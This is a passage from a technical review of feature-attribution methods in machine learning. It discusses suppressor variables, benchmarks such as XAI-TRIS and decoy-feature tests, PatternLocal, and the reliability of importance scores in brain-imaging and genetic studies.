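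The pattern describes the model's prediction, which may differ from the target. Suppose that a penalty on large weights leaves the model with weights of 1 and −0.5. The prediction is then $z+0.5d$, and its covariances with the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5, so the pattern gives the suppressor a nonzero value. This value is accurate, because the model's predictions do vary with the heartbeat.

Brain researchers regularly use the transformation. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, predicted traits of 1,858 children from correlations in activity between 419 brain regions. Their example of a suppressor is head movement in the scanner, which can contaminate one connection and account for almost all of the signal in another. They report that features were more consistent across regression models after the transformation.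 *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values of the patterns, because the signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the researcher codes the classes. A later section covers how reliable the transformed weights are at different sample sizes.

Another possible remedy is whitening, which replaces the inputs with uncorrelated mixtures of them before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether this reduces suppressors' scores. In the two-channel example, whitening helps only partly. The usual symmetric version changes the weights from $(1,-1)$ to about $(0.89,-0.45)$, and each new input mixes both channels.

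### A benchmark on linear data

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, measured how often attribution methods highlight suppressors. They generated images of 8 × 8 pixels from the formula

$$x=\lambda_1\,a\,y+\lambda_2\,b\,\rho+\lambda_3\,\eta.$$

Here $y$ is the class, −1 or 1, and $a$ is a fixed signal pattern in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor $\rho$ is a random number unrelated to the class that scales a fixed pattern $b$ in the upper left and upper right corners. The last term, $\eta$, is correlated noise in every pixel. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left.

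They set the signal's share $\lambda_1$ to 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08 and divided the rest equally between the distractor and the noise. For each setting they made 100 datasets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each and validated them on the other 200. At 0.08 the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. At 0 their accuracy was at chance on the validation images but reached 60% on the training images because they fitted noise.

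Wilming and colleagues counted a pixel as important only if it had a statistical relation to the class. They measured each method by the probability that it scored a random important pixel above a random unimportant one, where 0.5 is chance. Without any signal, every method was at chance. As the signal grew, the methods separated:

| Methods | Performance with a strong signal |
|---|---|
| Activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Close to 1 |
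| SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME, permutation importance, model reliance | About 0.6 |

Permutation importance shuffles one feature across cases and measures how much accuracy falls. Model reliance also shuffles one feature, but measures the change in the model's loss. Deep Taylor decomposition is related to LRP. Among the successful methods, FIRM measures how the average output varies with one feature, while PatternNet and PatternAttribution apply the idea of activation patterns to each unit of a network.

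Permutation importance, model reliance and LRP gave the lower left corner, which contained signal without the distractor, much lower scores than the upper right corner, which contained no signal. Removing the signal from the lower left made the methods perform even worse, because the classifier then had to rely more on the suppressors.

With linear data like these, a pixel is related to the class exactly when its covariance with the class is nonzero. The activation pattern estimates that covariance, so its success is not very surprising, because it computes almost the same quantity that the benchmark uses to define a correct answer. The more informative result is that the other methods identify the signal badly, even when the linear classifier is accurate. How often this happens outside a simulation is unknown, and Wilming and colleagues say that it is hard to estimate and probably differs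 between fields.

The maps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced for single images closely resembled their average maps and hardly reflected the image in question, so they may contain little information about an individual patient.

### A benchmark on non-linear data

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to problems that require a non-linear model. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

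- **Linear:** a T in the upper left marks one class and an L in the lower right marks the other.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are the same, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- **Moving shapes:** the T or L appears at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

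Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because background pixels near a shape share noise with the pixels inside the shape. For each combination of task and background, Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images and used 90% of them to train a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They included a model only if it reached 80% accuracy on test images.

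They then compared sixteen attribution methods with four maps that ignore the model: random numbers, the image itself and two edge-detection filters. One of their measures is the share of the total score that falls on the shapes. Another is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the score from where a method put it to where it belongs. They designed both to avoid heavily penalizing a model for using only part of a shape.

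Popular attribution methods often failed to do significantly better than random numbers or edge detection. Explanations also varied greatly between network types, even for the same task. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause, because the models were trained on 36,000 images and were reasonably accurate.

The linear benchmark's definition of importance does not work well for the XOR task. The T is bright in half of the images of each class, so none of its pixels is related to the class on its own, and the same is true of the L. If a feature had to be related to the target on its own to be important, no pixel in this task would be important. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem by also accepting features that are related to the target by construction, but a scientist with real data does not know the construction. A pixel in the T and a suppressor are both useless alone and useful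 in combination, so testing one feature at a time cannot distinguish them.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the Haufe transformation to single predictions of non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, works as follows:

1. Simplify the input if necessary, for example by dividing an image into superpixels.
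2. Fit a linear surrogate to the model around the input $x_\star$, using LIME or a similar method, and keep its weights $w$.
3. Take the real training cases and give each a weight that falls with its distance from $x_\star$.
4. Compute the surrogate's prediction $\tilde y=w^\top x$ for each of these cases.
5. Regress each feature on $\tilde y$, using the distance weights.

With a penalty $\lambda$ to stabilise the regression, the resulting scores are

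$$a=\frac{\text{Cov}_\star(x,\tilde y)}{\text{Var}_\star(\tilde y)+\lambda},$$

where the star means that cases near $x_\star$ count for more. The regression uses the surrogate's prediction rather than the true label so that the scores still describe the model.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with a version of the XOR problem. The inputs are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the class is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The best classifier uses $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, whose gradient is $(s_2,\,s_1,\,s_1-s_2)$. At $s_1=1$ and $s_2=3$ this is $(3,1,-2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets a larger score than $x_2$ in absolute value. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives $(3,1,0)$, so the score of $x_3$ becomes zero.

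They present this result as valid for any distance weighting that treats all directions alike, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole population. Nearby cases have different covariances. In the two-channel example with normally distributed data, suppose that the weight of a case at distance $r$ is $\exp(-r^2/2h^2)$. The scores are then proportional to

$$(1+h^2,\,-1).$$

The suppressor's score is 10% of the other feature's when the neighbourhood has width $h=3$, which covers nearly all the data, and 80% when $h=0.5$. A narrow neighbourhood thus gives the suppressor a high score again, while a wide one may mix regions where the model behaves differently.

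On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on the XOR task and on moving shapes with independent noise. On moving shapes with smoothed noise, it still beat the other attribution methods, but the edge filters did as well or better because the shapes have sharp edges. In another experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise, and PatternLocal remained stable while the other methods got worse. This is good evidence that PatternLocal reduces the effect of suppressors.

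The results were mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions. A convolutional network trained on 2,500 images distinguished compact lesions from irregular ones with over 90% accuracy. The table gives the earth mover's distance and the share of the score that fell outside the lesions, so lower is better throughout. "Top" includes only scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

| Method | Distance, all | Distance, top | Share outside, all | Share outside, top |
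|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

PatternLocal had the lowest distance only when the researchers kept just the top scores. Even then, 83% of its score fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, though the Integrated Gradients figure varied greatly from image to image. Part of PatternLocal's error comes from superpixels that extend beyond a lesion.

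The tuning is a bigger obstacle to using these results in practice, because it requires correct explanations to compare against, which a scientist with real patients doesn't have. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the neighbourhood width and other settings by comparing their method's explanations with the correct ones on validation images. They did the same for the competing methods that had settings to tune.

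PatternLocal also needs each feature to mean the same thing in every case, which is truer of aligned brain scans than of ordinary photographs. It must also have representative training cases near each input, which are hard to get in a small study. If only ten patients are close enough to count, two unrelated features will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.3, so the regression could easily produce a new false positive while removing an old one.

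### Is it an error to score a suppressor?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that giving importance to features that carry no information about the target is an error for most of the purposes people have in mind. They propose that a method has the statistical association property if it gives nonzero scores only to features related to the target. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP and both versions of SHAP lack this property. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature with no known link to the disease may reject a good model, and a scientist may pursue a feature that has nothing to do with the disease. Haufe and colleagues call on researchers to establish what users need to know and state it as a formal problem before designing a method and testing it against known answers.

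A nonzero score for $x_2$ is faithful to the model $x_1-x_2$, which does use $x_2$. One of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for Integrated Gradients even requires such a score. Under this axiom, if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the output, so the axiom applies here, and no method can satisfy both it and the statistical association property for this model.

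Faithfulness tests also support the reply. Replacing each patient's $x_2$ with another patient's raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, which is worse than always predicting the average. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues consider these tests flawed because the replacement breaks a correlation that holds in all real data. They also question what it means to "use" a feature. In real data the output equals $z$, which is independent of $x_2$, so the model includes $x_2$ to make its predictions unrelated to the heartbeat.

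The two sides are answering different questions, and for $x_2$ the answers differ:

| Question | Answer for $x_2$ | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if only $x_2$ changes? | Yes | Change $x_2$ and run the model |
| Do predictions vary with $x_2$ among real cases? | No | Apply the Haufe transformation |
| Is $x_2$ related to the target on its own? | No | Compare $x_2$ with $z$ in the data |
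| Does $x_2$ help when $x_1$ is already known? | Yes | Train with and without $x_2$ |

An engineer maintaining the model needs to know which channels it uses, because a faulty heartbeat sensor would ruin the predictions, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which channels contain the brain signal. The call for formal definitions is therefore persuasive, but the statistical association property is too narrow to be a general definition of correctness. A method could fail this criterion for reporting a feature the model really depends on, and the one-feature form of the criterion would exclude every pixel of the XOR task.

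Confusing the questions can cause harm when the suppressor is a protected attribute. Suppose that $x_1$ is a test score that measures ability $z$ plus a group difference $d$ unrelated to ability, and that $x_2$ records the group difference. An auditor who saw a high attribution score for $x_2$ might have it removed. The best remaining model is $x_1/2$, whose predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the group difference, up from zero in the original model. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) warns that a watermark in an image can get a high attribution score because the model is removing its effect. Attribution alone cannot distinguish this from using the watermark as a shortcut.

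### From the model to the phenomenon

Even a researcher who has answered all four questions in the table may not know how the phenomenon works. Consider households whose saving $z$ equals income $x_1$ minus spending $x_2$, all measured relative to the average. Suppose that households with higher spending also have higher incomes, by the same amount on average, so that saving is unrelated to spending. If the variances also match, these data have the same distribution as the heartbeat data, so the best model is again $x_1-x_2$ and every attribution method gives the same scores. But spending partly determines saving, so a household that cut its spending while its income stayed the same would save more, whereas removing the heartbeat from a recording would not change the brain signal.

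Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that effects can cancel in this way but consider such cases largely irrelevant in practice. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but the example shows that a researcher cannot tell from the model and the data alone whether $x_2$ is a nuisance or a cause, and also needs knowledge of the subject, such as heartbeats or household budgets.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this argument in general form. A reliable model's predictions match the outcomes, and a faithful explanation matches the model. Neither check looks at whether the model reaches its outputs in the way the phenomenon produces the outcomes. They support this with three cases:

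- **A cue that fails elsewhere.** DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that show left and right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals they lost about half of their performance.
- **A cue that holds everywhere anyone can test.** If sick patients always lie differently on the table, a model that reads posture and one that reads disease make identical predictions on all available data. Collecting more of the same data cannot separate them. Someone has to produce the missing combination, for instance by imaging every patient in the same position.
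- **A model that is right about every possible input.** Two such models can still compute their answers by different internal steps, and at most one set of steps matches the phenomenon's own.

In the last case, a faithful explanation of the matching model would be true of the world. But the researcher would have the same evidence of reliability and faithfulness with the other model, so this evidence cannot justify her belief.

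One objection is that researchers can build causal knowledge into the model from the start. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the knowledge then comes from the researcher, not from the explanation. Their conclusion applies to claims about mechanism. It still allows researchers to use explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that prior theory or further experiments support them, and to claim that a gene differs between two tissues, which they can check in the data without a model.

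*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 700 business research papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them. Of these 150, 42% went beyond explaining the model and drew conclusions about the data, such as which phone features customers prefer.

Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features. They checked whether the scores had the same signs as the true effects, ranked the features in the same order and identified the most important ones. Both methods typically failed, often even on the signs, and did worse as the number of features grew. They failed even when the features were independent and the model predicted well, so suppressors cannot be the only cause.

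Part of the explanation for SHAP is that, in a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the slope times the feature's distance from its average. If a feature has a slope of 2 and a customer is one unit below average, the score is −2 even though the effect is positive. Dividing each score by that distance recovers the slope. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped, as did averaging the explanations of several accurate models, but neither solved the problem completely. They recommend using explanations only to propose hypotheses about the data.

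Even the corrected score would not settle how to interpret a suppressor. The heartbeat channel's score is −1, which is the right slope for a regression of $z$ on both channels. Ragodos and colleagues would count that as true of the data, while Wilming and colleagues would count it as a false positive. Researchers who report a feature as "important in the data" therefore have to say whether they mean the feature's relation to the target on its own or its effect with the other features held fixed.

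## Too few samples and networks that fit irrelevant features

Networks trained on few samples can also depend on features that improve the fit to the training data but, unlike suppressors, do not improve predictions for new patients.

### How irrelevant features get into the model

If three points on a sheet of paper do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate any two groups into which someone divides them. The same is true with more features. A linear classifier with 59 features has 59 weights and a constant, so fitting 60 samples exactly means solving 60 equations for 60 unknowns:

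$$w\cdot x_i+b=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,60.$$

If no single hyperplane passes through all the samples, there is a solution for any labels, even labels from coin tosses. With more than 59 features there are infinitely many solutions. One of the breast cancer studies that Pilodiya and colleagues reviewed had complete data for 104 patients, so almost any 103 continuous measurements would be enough to fit its labels perfectly.

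Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 decoy features, which are inputs known to be unrelated to the target. In a sample of $n$ cases, the correlation between a decoy and the target typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.13 for 60 cases. With 60 cases, about 20 of the decoys will have a correlation stronger than 0.3 by chance, and the strongest will usually be about 0.43. If features are ranked by strength of correlation, a real feature with a correlation of 0.3 would rank about twentieth. With 1,000 cases instead of 60, the strongest decoy correlation would be about 0.11, and the real feature would rank first.

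Irrelevant features get weight even when the signal is perfect. Suppose one of 1,000 independent features equals the outcome exactly, and a linear model is trained on 60 cases. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This fit gives the real feature a weight of about 60/1,000 = 0.06 instead of 1, and a typical irrelevant feature a weight of about 0.006. The real feature still ranks first, but the 999 irrelevant features together get about 99% of the total absolute attribution score. The model's predictions for new cases have a correlation of only about 0.24 with the outcome.

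These scores are faithful to the model, because it does use the decoys. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers want to use attribution to find which features matter, but the ranking is right only if the network has already learned to use those features.

A model that has fitted only irrelevant features will perform at chance on new cases, so testing detects this worst outcome. When a model is moderately accurate, testing does not show which of the features it uses are irrelevant, and with few test cases the accuracy estimate is also uncertain.

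### Ten attribution methods on data with decoys

In the final version of that study, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024), Passemiers, Folco and colleagues measured how often attribution finds the real features among decoys. Each of their main datasets had 1,000 samples, half in each of two classes, and every feature was a random number between 0 and 1. They used four main tasks:

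- **RING:** a sample is positive if its first two features place it on a ring around the centre of the square.
- **XOR:** a sample is positive if exactly one of its first two features is above 0.5.
- **RING+XOR:** a sample is positive if two features meet a ring condition or two others meet an XOR condition.
- **RING+XOR+SUM:** a sample can also be positive because the sum of two further features, plus noise, is large.

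Each RING feature carries some information about the class on its own, while an XOR feature carries none without its partner. For each task, the researchers started with only the real features and added decoys in steps until the total reached 2,048.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each. To limit overfitting, they penalised large weights, added noise to the inputs and used early stopping, which ends training when the error on a set-aside part of the training data stops falling. They then applied ten attribution methods to held-out samples and averaged the absolute scores. These included the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, feature ablation and sampled Shapley values. They evaluated each method by the percentage of a task's $p$ real features that it ranked in the top $p$.

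For comparison, they tested several methods that don't explain a finished network. A random forest scores each feature by how well splits on it separate the classes, and TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for the same forest. LassoNet is a network trained with a penalty that removes features. Mutual information measures how much each feature alone reveals about the class, and mRMR selects informative features that don't repeat one another.

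The table gives the average percentage over all numbers of features. The last row is the average that a random ranking would get.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attribution methods | 29.5–34.1 | 55.3–57.6 | 32.9–35.8 | 52.5–54.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| TreeSHAP | 100.0 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 |
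| mRMR | 100.0 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Random ranking | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

The ten attribution methods had nearly the same scores. The plain gradient, for example, found an average of 31.8% of the real features on RING and 57.6% on XOR. These averages are inflated because they include the run without decoys, where every ranking scores 100%. Without that run, the plain gradient's average on RING falls to 25%, compared with 10% for a random ranking.

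LassoNet scored 81.8% on XOR, or nine elevenths. It found both features at each of the nine sizes up to 512, so it must have found neither at the other two sizes, 1,024 and 2,048.

Passemiers and colleagues repeated the tests with 250 and 500 samples, and mRMR, the tree-based methods and LassoNet again outperformed the rest. A fifth dataset had seven features that caused the outcome and many more that were only correlated with it. TreeSHAP did best, but placed only 28.6% of the causes in its top seven features. Nine of the ten attribution methods found 14.3%, or one in seven.

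### Misreading a network or reading one that learned little

A low score in this benchmark could mean that the attribution method misrepresented the network or that the network had not learned the task. On RING, low scores occurred mostly because the networks had not learned the task. With more than 32 features, every model except the random forest predicted at close to chance. Even a perfectly faithful method can find little in such a network, and its feature ranking reflects noise in the weights.

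The Shapley results support this interpretation. Sampled Shapley values ranked 33.3% of the real RING features at the top for the network, while TreeSHAP, which computes the same kind of score for the forest, reached 100%. Changing the model made far more difference than changing the attribution method. The ten methods also agreed with each other, as we would expect if they were all describing the same poor network.

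On XOR, most methods' results dropped sharply at 128 features. An average of 57.6% is about what a method would get if it ranked features perfectly when there were up to 64 and almost never found the relevant ones when there were more. This is consistent with a network that learns XOR when there are few irrelevant features and fails when there are many, with attribution succeeding or failing along with the network.

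The network failed even though the data contained enough information to identify the relevant pair of features. An exhaustive search could test each of the about 2.1 million pairs among the 2,048 features, checking how often the rule "exactly one is above 0.5" matches the labels. The real pair matches all 1,000 labels, while the best wrong pair would match only about 58% by chance. Passemiers and colleagues therefore blame the training procedure rather than the network's design, which is well suited to XOR. They also searched automatically for better settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, for up to 12 hours per dataset, but performance on the large versions of the tasks remained very low, at 0.570 on RING and 0.576 on XOR, where 0.5 is chance.

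The random forest succeeded on RING because it can find the features one at a time. Splitting the data on either RING feature produces purer groups, but a single split on an XOR feature does not. This is why the forest did much worse on XOR, and why mutual information did no better there than a random ranking.

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by memorising the training data. Passemiers and colleagues trained the same network without early stopping on 1,000 samples whose features were all decoys. With 64 decoys, it fitted all 1,000 labels. A linear classifier would need 999 features to guarantee such a fit, but the network has 1,329 weights and biases with only 64 inputs.

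A standard measure of this capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of classifier can fit for every possible labelling. It is $m+1$ for a linear classifier with $m$ features, which is why 59 features are enough for 60 samples. For a ReLU-type network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, it grows at least in proportion to

$$W L\log(W/L).$$

The main benchmark used early stopping, so its near-chance networks had probably learned very little rather than memorised the training data. Test accuracy is poor in both cases, but researchers can distinguish them by training accuracy, which is high only when the network has memorised the data. In either case, a faithful ranking gives almost no information about the target.

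In the earlier version of the study, Passemiers and colleagues penalized large weights a thousand times more strongly, and the plain gradient scored 25.8% on RING and 53.8% on XOR. The random forest's scores were the same in both versions, which is a further hint that these results depend on the network. But the gradient's scores differed by only a few percentage points, and some of that may be chance variation between training runs.

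### Real datasets

The four main tasks are deliberately hard. Many real features have some relation to the outcome on their own, and many real datasets contain more than two or six useful features. Passemiers and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on 11 real datasets. Nobody has published which features are relevant in these datasets, so the researchers trained a random forest on each method's top features and measured how well it predicted the outcome.

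On most of the 11 datasets the methods hardly differed. The random forest had the best average rank of the 21 methods, followed by LassoNet, gradient times input and feature ablation. The attribution methods did much better than on the artificial tasks, perhaps largely because almost any selection works when thousands of features are useful. Using a random forest to evaluate the selected features may also favour those that a random forest picked. mRMR came near the bottom, partly because it ran for more than three days on two datasets and automatically received the lowest rank there.

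The exception was MADELON, where relevant features are rare (only 20) and attribution again did badly. The forest trained on its own selection scored 0.965 and LassoNet's selection scored 0.950, but the selections of the ten attribution methods scored only 0.606 to 0.653.

Network attributions can pick out useful features in other settings. In *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, researchers kept only the small percentage of each recording that a deep network's saliency scores ranked highest and replaced the rest with zeros. A new classifier trained on the retained parts performed far better than one trained on randomly chosen parts. This is evidence that the scores identified information about the target, although random selection is a weak baseline.

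### Gene activity and DNA variants

Meng, Sun and colleagues studied the question at the scale of genetic data in *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*. They simulated outcomes from gene activity data with 26,000 features and from data on single-letter DNA variants (SNPs) with 350,000. Either 20, 100 or 500 of the features influenced the outcome, and the samples contained 1,000 or 5,000 people. The effects took seven forms, including linear, exponential and interacting ones.

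They tested DeepLIFT, LIME, feature ablation, occlusion and GradientSHAP (which averages gradients over random baselines) on the same type of network. They compared these with LASSO, a linear model whose penalty sets many weights to zero, and with three methods that select features during training: CancelOut, EAR-FS and GRACES. LIME, ablation and occlusion took too long to run on the SNPs.

The main measure was recall, the share of causal features that appear in a method's top list. The top 2% is 520 genes or 7,000 SNPs, and a random list of that length would have a recall of 2%. With 1,000 people and 20 causal features, the recall axes in the researchers' plots go up to about 60% for gene activity and about 20% for SNPs. With 500 causal features, they go up to about 30% and 10%, although these plots include lists as long as the top 10%, for which a random list would have a recall of 10%.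 So with 1,000 people and 500 causal SNPs among 350,000, even the best methods found few more than guessing would.

EAR-FS and GRACES performed best overall, and simpler statistical methods remained competitive when few features mattered and their effects were nearly linear. Meng and colleagues conclude that post-hoc attribution is more useful for interpreting and auditing models than for choosing features. That conclusion is sensible, but recall alone cannot show why attribution performed worse. As on RING, the cause could be the network, the attribution method or both.

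They also applied the methods to real cancer and brain data, selecting 100 features and measuring how well these predicted the outcome. This is a weaker test of whether the features are the right ones. In the tissue study by Yap and colleagues, random sets of genes grouped the samples nearly as well as the top-ranked genes.

### Sample size and split-half reliability

Researchers with real data usually don't know which features are correct, but they can check whether two samples give the same scores. To measure split-half reliability, they divide the participants into two groups, train a model on each and compare the two sets of scores.

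Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, tested whether feature weights in brain imaging are reliable in this sense. They predicted sex and a few cognitive measures from functional connectivity, which is the correlation in activity between pairs of brain regions. In samples of at most 400 people, the weights had poor reliability. Dividing the brain into more regions improved the predictions but made the weights less reliable.

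In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger samples would help. They used scans of 5,260 unrelated children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study. Their models predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health from each child's 87,571 connections between 419 brain regions. The researchers grouped the study's sites into ten clusters and split the clusters in half in all 126 possible ways. They also repeated the analysis with samples of 200, 400, 1,000 and 1,500.

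They used LASSO, linear ridge regression (a linear model that shrinks all weights), random forests and kernel ridge regression, none of which is a deep network. Kernel ridge regression predicts a child's score from other children's scores, giving more influence to children with similar connectivity. Here it can be rewritten as a linear model with one weight per connection.

They compared the two sets of scores with an intraclass correlation. If $f_{1,k}$ and $f_{2,k}$ are the scores of feature $k$ in the two halves, $K$ is the number of features, and $\bar f$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of all the scores together, then

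$$\text{ICC}=\frac{1}{Ks^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_{1,k}-\bar f)(f_{2,k}-\bar f).$$

This is 1 if the two halves give identical scores and close to 0 if the scores are unrelated. The table gives the averages for the full sample, with about 2,630 children in each half.

| Importance score | Cognition | Personality | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, Haufe-transformed weights | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
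| Kernel ridge, original weights | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| LASSO, original weights | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random forest, Haufe transformation | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Random forest, permutation importance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Each connection's own relation to the measure | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Reliability rose with sample size for every type of score, but the type of score mattered more. The original weights were too unreliable to use even with 2,630 children. Haufe-transformed weights, which measure how each input varies with the prediction, were more reliable with only 200.

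The reason is that a model can exchange weight between similar features at almost no cost. For a linear model, Chen, Ooi and colleagues show that the expected prediction error is

$$\text{Var}(\varepsilon)+E\left[\Delta w^\top\,\Sigma_x\,\Delta w\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the outcome, $\Delta w$ the error in the weights and $\Sigma_x$ the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose that two features with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.95, and that the model moves one unit of weight from one to the other. The prediction error rises by only 0.1, compared with 2 if the features were independent. Two samples can therefore produce very different weights and almost the same predictions.

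The near-zero result for permutation importance in random forests is at least partly due to the small size of the forests. To save time, the researchers limited each forest to 100 trees of depth 4. Such a forest contains at most 1,500 splits, so at least 98% of the connections never appear in it. A larger forest might have done better.

Measures that the models predicted more accurately also tended to have more reliable attribution scores. For kernel ridge regression, the correlation between accuracy and reliability across the 36 measures was 0.78 for Haufe-transformed weights and 0.97 for the original weights, so the trade-off that Tian and Zalesky found between accuracy and reliability is not universal. But a more accurate type of model did not necessarily have more reliable attribution scores. Linear ridge regression predicted cognition better than kernel ridge regression did (the correlations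 between predicted and actual values were 0.25 and 0.16), yet its Haufe-transformed weights were less reliable (0.68 against 0.75).

Prediction was weak throughout, with an average correlation between predicted and actual scores of at most 0.25 for cognition and 0.07 for personality and mental health. A model that predicts poorly can thus still produce reliable attribution scores if the sample is large enough to average out the noise.

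### Reliable scores can still be wrong

Let $f^*$ be the correct importance scores, $f_S$ the scores from a sample $S$, and $\bar f$ now the average of $f_S$ over all possible samples. Chen, Ooi and colleagues split the expected error into two parts:

$$E\,\|f^*-f_S\|^2=\|f^*-\bar f\|^2+E\,\|f_S-\bar f\|^2.$$

This follows from writing $f^*-f_S$ as $(f^*-\bar f)+(\bar f-f_S)$ and taking the squared length. The cross term averages to zero because $f_S$ averages to $\bar f$.

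The second part on the right is the variance between samples. The total error can't be smaller than this variance, so unreliable scores must be inaccurate. Reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because the first part, the bias, can be large even when the variance is zero. For example, if head movement contaminates the same connections in both halves of a study, the models trained on each half may both give those connections high scores, which would make the split-half reliability excellent.

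The same reasoning applies to deep networks because the decomposition assumes nothing about the model, but the figures in the table may not carry over. Like a linear model, a deep network can shift weight between similar features. Its scores also vary with the random seed, which a later section covers.

### Selecting features during training

LassoNet was the only network in Passemiers and colleagues' comparison that they singled out for not fitting the labels of the decoy-only data at any size up to 2,048 features, though two other designs also resisted to some extent. It adds a linear model to a network, so that its output is

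$$\hat y=\sigma\left(\theta^\top x+f_W(x)\right),$$

where $\theta$ contains the linear weights, $f_W$ is the network and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. It then uses held-out data to choose how many features to keep. Passemiers and colleagues credit this last step for its resistance to decoys.

However, a network that does not fit decoys can still fail to learn the signal. FSNet, another selection network, did not fit the decoy-only labels either, but with 32 or more features it also failed to fit XOR. LassoNet did hardly better on RING than the attribution methods, which suggests that sparsity helps only if the network can learn the signal.

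Passemiers and colleagues suggest guiding networks with simple statistics such as mutual information. *MAFS* (2026) similarly combines several statistical filters with a neural network. In tests on simulated data, cancer gene activity and Alzheimer's disease data, it kept more of the informative features and selected features more stably than the alternatives. A filter that scores one feature at a time would still not help with XOR.

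Another approach is to limit the share of irrelevant features among those selected. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2026) presents a procedure for deep networks that approximately controls the expected value of this share, called the false discovery rate. It works for many architectures, provided that the first layer is fully connected. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data were generated, and it does not ensure that the procedure will find the relevant features. If a network has learned almost nothing, selecting no features is the safest way to limit false discoveries.

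Tree models are a good choice when features are individually informative, as on RING and apparently in many of the real datasets. However, they can miss features that matter only in combination, as on XOR. A small forest also has too few splits to give repeatable scores when there are many correlated features, as in the brain imaging results.

### Borrowing from larger datasets

When researchers can't recruit more patients, they can reuse a model from a larger study. The usual method, transfer learning, trains a network on the large dataset and then continues training it on the small one. Chen, An and colleagues (2024), in *Multilayer meta-matching*, found that with fewer than 50 participants, transfer learning predicted worse than kernel ridge regression trained on the small dataset alone. A whole network that continues training on so few people can fit the noise in their data.

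Meta-matching changes much less. It relies on the fact that many human traits are correlated, so a trait in a small study probably resembles some trait in a large one. In its original form, it works as follows:

1. Train a deep network on the large dataset to predict many traits from brain connectivity. The UK Biobank provided 36,834 people and 67 traits.
2. Run the participants of the small study through this network and record its 67 predictions for each of them.
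3. Train a simple model to predict the new trait from those 67 numbers.

The last model therefore has 67 inputs instead of 87,571. With unconstrained weights, it can still fit the labels of 50 people perfectly, but far fewer inputs are likely to correlate with the labels by chance.

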